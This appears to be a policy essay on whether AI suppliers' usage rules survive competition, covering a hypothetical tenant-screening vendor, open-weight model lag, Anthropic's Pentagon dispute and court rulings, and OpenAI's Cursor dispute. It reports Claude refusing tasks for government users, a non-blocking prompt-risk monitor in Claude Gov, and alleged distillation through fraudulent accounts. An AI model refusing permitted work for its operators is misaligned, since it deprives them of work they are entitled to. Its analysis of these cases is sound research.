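On Bedrock, Lodgerank could start sending its requests to Qwen without opening a new account. Making sure that the product still works would be harder. A prompt that makes Claude weigh an applicant's references sensibly may lead another model to ignore them. Lodgerank would have to rewrite its prompts, test the new rankings for accuracy and bias, and explain to landlords why similar applicants were now ranked in a different order.

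Suppose the switch costs Lodgerank $30,000 in staff time, and it still collects $30,000 a month from landlords. If dropping the human review raised its income by 5%, or $1,500 a month, the switch would pay for itself in 20 months. If a promise of ten-second decisions raised its income by 20%, it would take five months. Lodgerank also has to repeat much of the testing whenever it adopts a newer version of Claude, so switching developers at that point would cost less.

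Ramp's economist goes further in *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*, calling the cost of switching between Anthropic's models and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, "minimal". Hopkins and colleagues say moving an application can be costly. Both may well be right, because a programmer can try a different coding assistant in an afternoon, but a vendor has to retest a product that other people rely on.

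Many companies already pay a second supplier. Kharazian found in *Anthropic's breakout month* that 16% of businesses in Ramp's data paid both OpenAI and Anthropic, up from 8% a year earlier. The overlap seems larger among big companies. a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* cites a panel of about 1,000 mid-sized and large firms in which around 85% used OpenAI and 55% used Anthropic, so at least about 40% must have used both. These firms can leave either supplier more easily because they have already approved the other's contract and security.

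Companies switch suppliers when they have a good enough reason. Willison (2024) quotes a survey by Menlo Ventures in which OpenAI's share of the enterprise market fell from 50% to 34%, while Anthropic's doubled from 12% to 24%. The most common reasons for moving to a new model were security and safety (46%), price (44%), performance (42%) and wider capabilities (41%). Menlo's 2025 survey of 150 technical leaders found that performance determined the choice of supplier, according to BigDATAwire's *Menlo Ventures Report* (2025). Menlo has invested in Anthropic, but its results suggest that usage rules are seldom the main reason companies leave. However, a survey of all customers could easily miss the few whose business depends on breaking a supplier's rules.

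### How far open-weight models lag

In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Epoch combines results from many benchmarks into one score. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. This test is generous, because the open-weight model has to come out ahead in only 5% of simulated re-runs of the data. If the open-weight model's estimated score has to be higher than the leading model's, the lag grows to six months.

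The average gap was 8 points. For example, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, came out in April with a score of 151.6. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4.

Newer estimates cover particular skills:

- On cyber tasks, the lag was 6–7 months in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The best open-weight model was GLM-5.3 from Zhipu, a Chinese developer also known as Z.ai.
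- On a test of visual reasoning about IKEA furniture, Epoch found a lag of about 7 months in September.
- Britain's AI Security Institute, AISI, put Zhipu's earlier GLM-5.2 4–7 months behind on cyber tasks, compared with 6–10 months in its internal tests of earlier models.

The American government's testing centre, CAISI, also found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models, although it was probably the best open-weight model when it came out.

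The true lag may be longer than the average. Epoch points out that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them harder for the public ones, and that closed developers do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public benchmarks may understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But it also notes that private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often run open models through third-party services that may make them perform worse.

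A lag in months also doesn't show how much better the newest model is. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released only 3.4 months earlier. Both models scored 51 on another combined index, but Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60.

### Why the same lag matters to some vendors and not others

A security company may lose customers within weeks if a rival's model finds flaws that its own model misses. It therefore needs the best model available, and an open-weight model that matches the best one from last spring is a poor substitute. By the time the open-weight model catches up, closed developers have usually released something better, so the company still has a reason to stay with them and accept their rules.

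Tenant screening needs a much less capable model. Suppose a ranking product worked well in late 2024 on GPT-4o, whose November version scores 129 on Epoch's index. OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, has been available since August 2025 and scores 141. Better closed models have come out since, but reading payslips has not become harder. Once open-weight models are good enough for a task, the closed supplier loses most of its power over vendors that need nothing better.

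Running the model is also becoming easier. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of leading models within a year. If Lodgerank instead rented a suitable server at $4 an hour for 730 hours a month, it would pay $2,920, compared with the $2,000 it pays Anthropic in the earlier example. At ten times the traffic, its Anthropic bill would be $20,000 a month, while it might need only three servers, which would cost $8,760 plus the pay of somebody to keep them running.

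Businesses that want to avoid this work can use an inference platform, a company that runs open-weight models for others and charges by use. Ramp found that some of its fastest-growing vendors in spring 2026 were inference platforms. These platforms can impose their own policies, but a business can try several platforms to find one with lenient terms.

Chinese models have so far had no visible effect on the share of businesses that pay OpenAI or Anthropic, according to Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*. That may change, since Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth.

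### Anthropic's ownership rule

In September 2025 Anthropic chose to stop selling to a group of paying customers because of who owned them. Companies based in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already could not buy its commercial services, but some still used Claude through subsidiaries in other countries. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (Anthropic, 2025) barred any organisation controlled from an unsupported region through its ownership, wherever it operated. This includes any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in such a region. If a Chinese property group bought 51% of Lodgerank, the Chicago start-up would lose access to Claude even if it followed every other rule.

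Anthropic gave two main reasons for blocking sales to Chinese-owned companies. Chinese law can compel companies to share data or help the intelligence services, so a subsidiary's work with Claude might serve the military. Such companies could also use Claude's outputs to train competing models. The decision was new in restricting companies by ownership. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) described it as the first time an American AI company had limited sales to China, but CNA reported that ChatGPT was already unavailable there.

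An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the rule would affect revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to CNA. A $300 million loss would be 10% of $3 billion in annual revenue. Menlo Ventures had just estimated companies' spending on language models at $8.4 billion and ranked Anthropic first among suppliers to businesses, so Anthropic may well have lost less than 10% of its revenue. But the 10% limit applies to profit, and the executive gave no profit figure.

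This is still the clearest evidence that a model supplier will give up a substantial sum to keep a restriction. It is weaker evidence that a supplier would do the same for a rule such as human review. The ownership rule also protected Anthropic from competitors that might copy Claude, and it matched the views of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had publicly called for technological sanctions on China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025). Requiring human review to protect applicants from being wrongly ranked does not benefit Anthropic's business in a comparable way.

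The excluded companies quickly had an alternative supplier. Zhipu immediately offered to help Claude users move to its own models. Its GLM-4.6, released at the end of that month, scored 141.4 on Epoch's index, against 144.7 for Claude Opus 4.1, which came out in August. By April 2026, Zhipu's GLM-5.1 had reached 149.9, level with Claude Opus 4.5 from the previous November. It is unclear how many companies accepted Zhipu's offer.

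Even if all of these companies switched supplier, the rule could still have achieved part of its purpose. Anthropic wanted to keep its best models away from them, and having to use a model several months behind is a real disadvantage for a military contractor. A rule requiring human review can't partly succeed in this way. If a vendor moves from Claude to GLM to avoid the review, its applicants lose the protection completely, and the fact that the new model is slightly worse doesn't help them.

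### Which side of 10%

The 10% limit came from invented figures, but it gives a rough idea of which rules a supplier could afford.

| Rule | Where a restricted business could go | Likely loss of covered profit |
|---|---|---|
| A model supplier bans fraud and malware | An open-weight model or a laxer supplier, but few honest customers need to leave | Below 10% |
| A developer limits the cyber use of its strongest model | Another closed model, or an open-weight one 6–7 months behind | Below 10% if closed rivals have similar limits |
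| A model supplier requires human review of tenant rankings | Several closed and open-weight models that do the job well enough | Above 10% if many vendors sell speed |
| A cloud requires the same review for every model it hosts | Another cloud, after moving the whole product | Probably below 10% |
| Apple requires the same review in every screening app | A website or Android | Probably below 10% |

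The third row is the worst for Lodgerank's applicants. If only two of the ten vendors sell ten-second decisions and both leave, the supplier loses 20% of the profit the rule covers. A careful supplier might also lose business without noticing, because some vendors will read the policy before signing up and choose another model.

However, tenant screening is probably a tiny part of Anthropic's income, so losing every vendor in that market would barely affect the company. A supplier in that position can keep an unprofitable rule out of principle or because nobody bothers to repeal it. Keeping the rule is harder if it also covers bigger markets such as medicine and insurance.

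Anthropic's rising share in Ramp's data shows that a supplier with a long list of restrictions can still grow quickly. The data can't show whether requiring human review affects that growth, because the latest figures are from August, before the current policy took effect in November, and because most of those customers have no reason to rank tenants.

The table also suggests that clouds and app stores are better placed than model developers to impose a review requirement. A vendor that swaps Claude for Qwen on Bedrock must still follow AWS's oversight rule. However, that rule requires less than Anthropic's, and Apple has no such rule.

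### Could suppliers agree on the same rule?

If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all required human review, a vendor could not avoid it by switching between them. But competition law makes it risky for the three companies to agree on such a requirement. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union contains a similar prohibition. A supplier may normally refuse a customer on its own, but competitors who agree to refuse the same customers may be organising an illegal boycott.

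A good motive is not a reliable defence against an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body had forbidden its members to compete on price for engineering work, arguing that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous structures. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the law is based on the assumption that competition is good for the public, and it would not let an industry decide otherwise for itself. A vendor of ten-second decisions could cite this case and argue that the suppliers had agreed to suppress a faster and cheaper product.

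European law allows some restrictive agreements that bring wider benefits, but consumers must receive a fair share of those benefits. A human-review requirement would find that condition hard to meet, because the consumers are landlords and most of the benefit goes to applicants. The restriction must also be indispensable, and a vendor could argue that it isn't, because a legislature might impose the same rule.

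Competition authorities have good reasons for suspicion, because companies that meet to discuss safety could also discuss prices, and a rule that is expensive to follow may keep small competitors out. Some of the biggest suppliers already have close financial ties. Cen and colleagues found investment links between Google and Anthropic in 40 separate months, and Amazon agreed in 2023 to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic.

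Suppliers can get similar rules in safer ways. One supplier can publish a requirement and hope that others copy it, which is generally lawful if each decides independently. Suppliers can also recommend good practice and leave each company free to ignore it, as OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs did in 2022. Neither approach binds a company that starts losing customers because of the rule. A law would, and suppliers can lobby for one together far more safely than they can agree among themselves whom to refuse.

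Even a lawful agreement would not cover Zhipu, Moonshot or any other open-weight developer that did not join. Their models are good enough for tenant screening, so vendors who wanted to skip the review could still switch to them. An agreement would work much better for advanced cyber tasks, where open-weight models are further behind. But customers would have nowhere else to buy an equally good model, and a competition authority would have the most reason to object.

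## Whether upstream limits survive a government that rejects them

A tenant-screening vendor that dislikes a supplier's rule can do little more than leave, but a government can also tell the supplier's other customers to leave. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tried this in 2026 after Anthropic refused to let it use Claude for every lawful purpose.

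### The contract and the two exceptions

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The fullest account of what followed is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which decided one of Anthropic's two lawsuits. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national-security work, and that July it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

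The Pentagon never had to follow Anthropic's standard policy in full. The policy lets Anthropic agree on different restrictions with certain government customers, and Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation* describes an addendum for military and intelligence users. By January 2026 the Pentagon's terms, which the lawsuits made public, allowed foreign-intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. They still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human control.

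Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the two prohibitions. It could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and it could not change or shut down a model after delivering it. Claude Gov included a monitor that gave each prompt a risk score, but the monitor could not block anything and Anthropic could not read the scores.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its own AI platform. It told Anthropic to remove every restriction and let the department, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Over the next three months, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft terms with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

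Amodei gave a different reason for each prohibition. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible forms of it that existing law was not written to address. Suppose officials may lawfully read any of ten million scattered records about Americans. The law hardly needs to forbid reading them all when that would take thousands of staff, but a model might combine them in an afternoon. An "all lawful uses" term would not prevent this, because it would be lawful.

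The objection to autonomous weapons should therefore weaken as Claude improves, while the objection to surveillance should get stronger.

### From the deadline to the designations

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" provision in every contract for AI services. On 24 February he met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the provision. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label normally reserved for firms tied to foreign adversaries. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions. It is hard to reconcile calling the company a danger to national security with treating it as essential.

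Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

On 4 March Anthropic received two letters, each designating it a supply chain risk under a different law. That same morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

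### What contractors had to do

Taken literally, Hegseth's announcement meant that an aircraft manufacturer could not use Claude to write its marketing emails. The government later conceded that no statute authorised an order that broad. But in the month before a court suspended the order, more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns about it. One partner switched to a competing model for its work for the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency.

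In a narrower order on 5 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from its systems and barred contractors from using them in their work for the department.

Suppose Lodgerank also had a Pentagon contract to allocate flats near an army base. According to a guide for contractors on Mondaq, a contractor has to remove Claude only after a contracting officer directs it to in writing. Lodgerank would then have to take Claude out of the army's version, stop using it for other work on that contract and check its subcontractors. It could probably keep using Claude for private landlords if it could show that the two products were separate. But it would have to maintain and test both versions, and a small firm might find it easier to give up Claude altogether. Anthropic could therefore lose more business from the designation than the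 law requires.

The Pentagon also asked contractors to certify that they weren't using Anthropic's products. But Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) noted on 19 October that the department hadn't posted a formal exclusion order in the federal contracting database, which it must do to apply the exclusion broadly.

### Two laws and two rulings

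According to Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures*, Anthropic sued in two courts because Congress requires challenges under one of the laws to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. The challenge under the other law went to Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling | Lin, 27 August: unlawful | D.C. Circuit, 25 September: lawful, 2–1 |
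| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Is a bad motive necessary? | Yes | No, according to the majority; yes, according to the dissent |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
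| Lack of advance notice | Violated Anthropic's rights | Made no difference to the outcome |

Lin held that § 3252 is aimed at covert acts, such as hiding malicious code in a product, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. The government at first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during a military operation, but dropped that argument after Anthropic submitted evidence that it had no access to a model once the Pentagon was using it. The government then argued that Anthropic might sabotage a future version, but the Pentagon and its contractors test each version before using it, and many other software suppliers could attempt the same thing. Lin concluded that Anthropic differed from those suppliers only because it had questioned the Pentagon and publicly explained its refusal.

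The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. The law required it to consider less drastic measures, but Lin found no sign that it had. The Pentagon's own regulations assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it, in four pages, while he was negotiating the contract. Lin's ruling does not require the Pentagon to buy Claude, and she stressed that it may choose any supplier.

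Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the D.C. Circuit majority and joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as "manipulating" its design, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

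The majority relied on past disputes as well as predictions. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Claude had refused tasks for government users more than once, and that Anthropic and the Pentagon had disagreed over whether their contract barred Claude's use in an overseas military operation. The majority found it reasonable for the Pentagon to fear that people could die if the model refused during a mission.

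These disputes look less serious in Lin's order. She describes refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and says Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. She also describes an Anthropic executive questioning Claude's use in an operation, but Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designations that the company did not object. If the majority had the same incidents in mind, its evidence was fairly weak, though a court that defers to the military on national security may not require much.

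Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought § 4713 also requires malicious intent and that the Pentagon had therefore used it unlawfully. Anthropic had argued that "otherwise manipulate" takes its meaning from the words before it, such as "sabotage". By the same logic, a courthouse sign banning "knives, guns and other items" does not ban handbags. The majority's reading has some support in the text, though, since Congress put "maliciously" before only one of the verbs.

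The different wording explains why the courts disagreed about whether a bad motive was required, but not why Lin found that the Pentagon was punishing Anthropic's speech while the D.C. Circuit, considering much the same events, found no causal connection.

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to reconsider, arguing that the law now "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests rarely succeed, but Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the designation under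 § 4713 stands, while Lin's injunction blocks the other designation.

### The case for each side

The Pentagon mainly argues that an army can't fight with equipment whose use the supplier can veto. Michael told the court that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had suggested the department call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. By the Pentagon's reasoning, an officer facing an incoming missile can't wait for Anthropic to answer the phone. Even if Anthropic couldn't switch Claude off, Claude's training might make it refuse an order that nobody had thought to test. At the appeal hearing in May, Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

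Contractors could have a similar problem. Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Michael defended the designation on CNBC on 20 November by asking who is in the department's supply chain "besides weapons developers". He complained that Anthropic's terms prohibit weapons development and battlefield management. These restrictions are much broader than the two in dispute. He may have meant Anthropic's standard policy, which bans designing weapons and would apply to a contractor that bought Claude commercially.

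Anthropic replies that declining a job is different from commanding the customer. The difference is clearer when the company offers to help the customer find an alternative, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. He also said that the Pentagon makes military decisions and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. The Pentagon had accepted the limits for two years and praised Claude throughout.

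Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether a logistics company that refused to send staff into a war zone without protection would be a supply chain risk after the appeal ruling.

Both arguments are sound within limits, and both allow the Pentagon to switch to another supplier. The Pentagon's argument also supports keeping Claude out of products that contractors build for the military, since a refusal there could disrupt an operation. It does not justify barring those contractors from using Claude in their marketing departments, and the government no longer defends that part of Hegseth's order.

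The appeal ruling also affects suppliers' most effective safeguard, training a model to refuse. Under the majority's reading, that training can make the supplier a supply chain risk. The argument isn't limited to Anthropic, because other developers also train their models to refuse some requests. Suppliers that want military customers now have a reason to train fewer refusals into the versions they sell to the military.

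### What the replacements accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. Hegseth's January order required an "any lawful use" provision in the department's AI contracts, which left replacement suppliers little room to insist on the exceptions Anthropic wanted. Hegseth had told Amodei that the department had many other vendors and that none of them had raised Anthropic's concerns.

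OpenAI's agreement reportedly included a "safety layer". Amodei called it "safety theater" in a staff memo published by The Information, though he was writing about a rival that had just replaced his company. An "all lawful uses" contract can contain real safeguards, depending on what they add to existing law. A promise to follow current surveillance law places no new limits on the Pentagon. A filter that blocks some lawful surveillance would be much like Anthropic's exception, and under the D.C. Circuit's reading it could also expose OpenAI to exclusion.

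Anthropic kept its limits, and the Pentagon had another supplier by the end of the day, which is close to what the sceptics predict. The people those limits were meant to protect gained little if the new supplier would do the work Anthropic refused. Anthropic's refusal could still help them if the replacement was less capable or had effective limits of its own.

Hegseth's order applies only to his own department. The General Services Administration, which arranges purchases for much of the federal government, suspended Anthropic's models on 27 February and restored them on 3 April, after Lin's preliminary injunction. The appeal ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government, so civilian agencies can have it as an approved supplier even while the Pentagon treats it as a security risk.

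Even the national-security agencies did not entirely stop using Anthropic's models. The Pentagon used them in the Iran war after the talks had failed, according to Freedom Bunker. The National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, began using Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding software flaws, in April, according to news reports that Lin cites. Michael later called Mythos "a separate national security moment". A supplier with an unusually capable model evidently has some bargaining power even with a government that has blacklisted it.

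A government may also want a supplier to restrict its users more. In June 2026 an order suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic can enforce its own rules because it controls the models it hosts, and that control also lets a government enforce rules through the company.

### What the refusal cost Anthropic

The contract was worth at most $200 million over two years, but Anthropic told Lin's court that the full set of bans would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". It expected to lose 50–100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other customers connected to the Pentagon.

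Anthropic had a reason to give the court a high estimate, since it was trying to prove serious harm, but the government did not rebut the estimate. In April the D.C. Circuit accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm. It still refused to suspend the designation, and described the harm as a "relatively contained risk" to one company, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

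The actual loss is probably smaller than the forecast, which assumed that every ban would take effect. Lin's injunction blocked the broadest bans within weeks, though nervous customers may have stayed away anyway. Anthropic itself still estimates its lost business in the billions, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

The dispute did not stop investors from buying Anthropic's shares. The company raised $81.3 billion, about 400 times the maximum value of the Pentagon contract, when it went public on 19 November. It might have raised more without the designation, but it could afford to lose the contract.

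Unlike other customers, a government can make others leave with it, which explains the gap between $100 million a year and several billion. In the ten-vendor market, the supplier breaks even if one vendor leaves. If that vendor were a government that could make two others leave as well, the supplier would lose 30% of the profit the rule covers, three times the break-even loss. The designation worked this way because it put contractors' business at risk as well as the Pentagon's own.

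Anthropic kept its two prohibitions anyway. They protect people outside the contract, whereas its ban on Chinese-owned customers also protected Anthropic from competitors. Anthropic probably gained some goodwill from customers and staff who agreed with it, but it could not have counted on that being worth billions. Its decision is therefore better evidence than the Chinese ownership rule that a supplier will bear a large cost to keep a limit that benefits others.

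Anthropic's refusal is weak evidence about what other suppliers would do. Trade associations told Judge Lin's court that their members feared similar treatment, and many government contractors have far fewer customers outside government than Anthropic does. A supplier that depended on the Pentagon for half its revenue could hardly have refused.

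## Whose interests the rules serve, and how they change

Anthropic risked billions of dollars to keep two limits that protect people who aren't parties to its Pentagon contract. The policy that binds Lodgerank also contains rules that mainly protect Anthropic, and a supplier could enforce those rules without caring about outsiders.

### Who would miss each rule

Rules are easier to sort by who would be worse off without them than by the supplier's motive, because nearly every rule spares the supplier some bad press. If Anthropic dropped its human-review requirement, applicants would suffer. If it dropped its bans on content that promotes suicide or eating disorders, the people most at risk would be its customers' users, who can at least complain or leave.

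Most of the rules that protect Anthropic itself are in a section headed "Do Not Abuse Our Platform". Customers may not evade payment, train an AI model on Claude's outputs without permission, or resell access through unauthorised means. In its consumer terms, Anthropic also prohibits using its services to develop competing products. Whenever Anthropic launches a product, that ban extends to any users' projects that compete with the new product.

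The resale rule specifically covers services that route requests through consumer subscriptions. Suppose a subscription costs $200 a month and allows usage that would cost a business $1,000 at the metered price. Anthropic can afford this if most subscribers use far less. A reseller who uses each subscription to the limit and sells the capacity for $500 makes $300, and Anthropic loses a customer who might have paid $1,000. The resale leaves no applicant for a flat worse off, but a fraudster whom Anthropic has banned could return as one of the reseller's anonymous customers, so the rule also helps Anthropic enforce its other rules.

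Suppliers sometimes drop rules that serve their own interests, as Meta did when it allowed training on Llama's outputs. A supplier can judge such a rule by revenue alone and abandon it once wider adoption would earn more than protection from copying.

It is less obvious who benefits from one rule in Anthropic's latest revision, which since November has barred users from "sustained and needless" cruelty towards the company's models. Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?* quotes the company as "highly uncertain" whether Claude has any moral status. Ordinary frustration, criticism, testing and dark fiction remain allowed. Anthropic enforces the rule mainly by letting Claude end the conversation, which it could already do in Claude.ai and Claude Code, according to Teknófilo's *Anthropic prohíbe tratar con crueldad a Claude* (2026). The rule costs Anthropic almost nothing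 and probably drives away very few paying customers.

### Copying a model's abilities

Bans on distillation can protect both the supplier and the public. A developer who trains a new model on Claude's answers gets some of Claude's abilities without paying to develop them. The new model may not be trained to refuse dangerous requests, as Claude is, and Anthropic cannot suspend anyone who uses it. The public has good reason to want the ban if the copied ability is finding flaws in hospital networks.

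However, the ban covers much more than dangerous abilities. Suppose Lodgerank saves 50,000 of Claude's payslip summaries and uses them to train a small model that only reads payslips. This endangers nobody, but Anthropic's policy forbids it unless Anthropic agrees. A rule written only for safety could have exempted narrow models like this one.

The ban also makes leaving Claude more expensive. In the earlier example, Lodgerank needed 20 months without human review to recover the $30,000 cost of leaving. If it could train an open-weight model to imitate Claude's rankings, the move might cost only $10,000 and pay for itself in under seven months. The ban serves Anthropic, but by keeping the cost of leaving high, it also helps the company maintain the review requirement, which serves applicants. That high cost would help Anthropic maintain a price increase just as well.

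Copying by other developers could matter more, because it improves the models that vendors can switch to if they want to escape a provider's rules. In June 2026 Anthropic publicly accused Alibaba, which develops one such model, Qwen, of using 25,000 fraudulent accounts to harvest Claude's capabilities, according to Azumo's *OpenAI Designs Silicon, SpaceX Sells $27B in Compute, Anthropic Writes Congress* (2026).

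### OpenAI and Cursor

Distillation was also behind one of the year's biggest disputes between a supplier and a deployer. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, absorbed xAI in February 2026. On 14 August it completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, a code editor that had worked with OpenAI for nearly four years. Two weeks later OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor. It proposed a shutoff date of 12 November and said Cursor would get no new models in the meantime.

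OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) says the company could not trust the new owner to follow its terms. Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms. Benzinga reports that his testimony concerned xAI's distillation of OpenAI's models to train Grok. OpenAI also said it had a new level of accountability for how customers used Astra, its forthcoming model. It had to decide quickly because the contract gave it only a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership. Its announcement did not accuse Cursor itself of breaking any rule.

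OpenAI had a commercial reason too. SpaceX wanted Cursor so that it could compete with coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex, according to Fortune (2026). *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), a commentary by the market-research firm IDC, argues that the decision made access to models a means of competing and strengthened Codex.

But OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract allowed, and developers could have kept using its models in Cursor through their own OpenAI accounts. A company that only wanted to hurt a rival would be unlikely to offer that option. The option also fits OpenAI's stated concern, because each developer would then have had a direct contract with OpenAI. It was limited, though, because several of Cursor's most convenient features depended on access through Cursor itself (Popular AI, 2026, *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off*).

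OpenAI did not go through with the cut-off. On 12 November it extended Cursor's access without setting a new deadline, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that SpaceX had by then renamed the editor Grok Build, and that it now offers OpenAI's whole GPT-6 family, including Astra.

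OpenAI said the agreement included stronger protections for its models and their outputs, but it did not describe them. Neither company disclosed the financial terms, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). Clubic relays TechCrunch's unconfirmed guesses that OpenAI wanted more revenue before going public and that SpaceX hoped to sell OpenAI computing power. The public therefore can't tell whether better safeguards or more money resolved the dispute.

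OpenAI seems to have used the threat of cutting off a very large customer to get better terms from it. As far as outsiders can tell, those terms mainly protect OpenAI.

### What other deployers can learn from Cursor

The Cursor dispute shows that a deployer can follow every rule and still nearly lose its supplier because its owner changes. Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned customers has a similar effect, but vendors can at least know in advance which buyers to avoid. Cursor's founders had no similar way to learn whether OpenAI trusted Elon Musk. A start-up that hopes to sell itself should therefore check its model contract for terms on a change of ownership, and a careful buyer will ask the supplier about the sale before paying.

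OpenAI gave Cursor 76 days' notice, but it usually gives six months when it retires a widely available model, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026). Developers usually get more than twice as long to replace one old model as Cursor had to prepare for losing all of OpenAI's models. Lodgerank would have even less time, because AWS and Anthropic can each end their standard contracts on 30 days' notice. It also has no owner as large as SpaceX to negotiate for it.

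As an alternative, Cursor had built its own coding model, Composer 2, from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot. But two committees of the US House of Representatives investigated American companies' use of Chinese models, and Cursor told them it would explore phasing such models out, according to UA.News' *Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models*. A business that uses an open-weight model to depend less on a supplier may face objections from its own government over where the model came from.

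### Anthropic's rules since 2024

If competition weakens costly rules, successive versions of the same policy should show it. Anthropic introduced its requirements for high-risk uses in June 2024. *Updating our Usage Policy* (2024) explains that some decisions have significant consequences for individuals and require specialised expertise. The 2024 requirements covered decisions about who could rent a home, so Lodgerank would have needed a qualified professional to review its rankings.

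The next revision, which took effect in September 2025, narrowed that rule. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) says the requirements apply when a model's outputs are "consumer-facing", and not to dealings between businesses. Lodgerank sells its rankings to landlords and applicants never see them, so on a literal reading it probably no longer had to provide human review. Anthropic attributed the change to more businesses using Claude, which is close to what the sceptics would predict.

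But since November 2026 the requirements have again applied to anyone who uses Claude to make a high-risk recommendation, whoever receives it. If the literal reading is right, vendors like Lodgerank were exempt for about 14 months.

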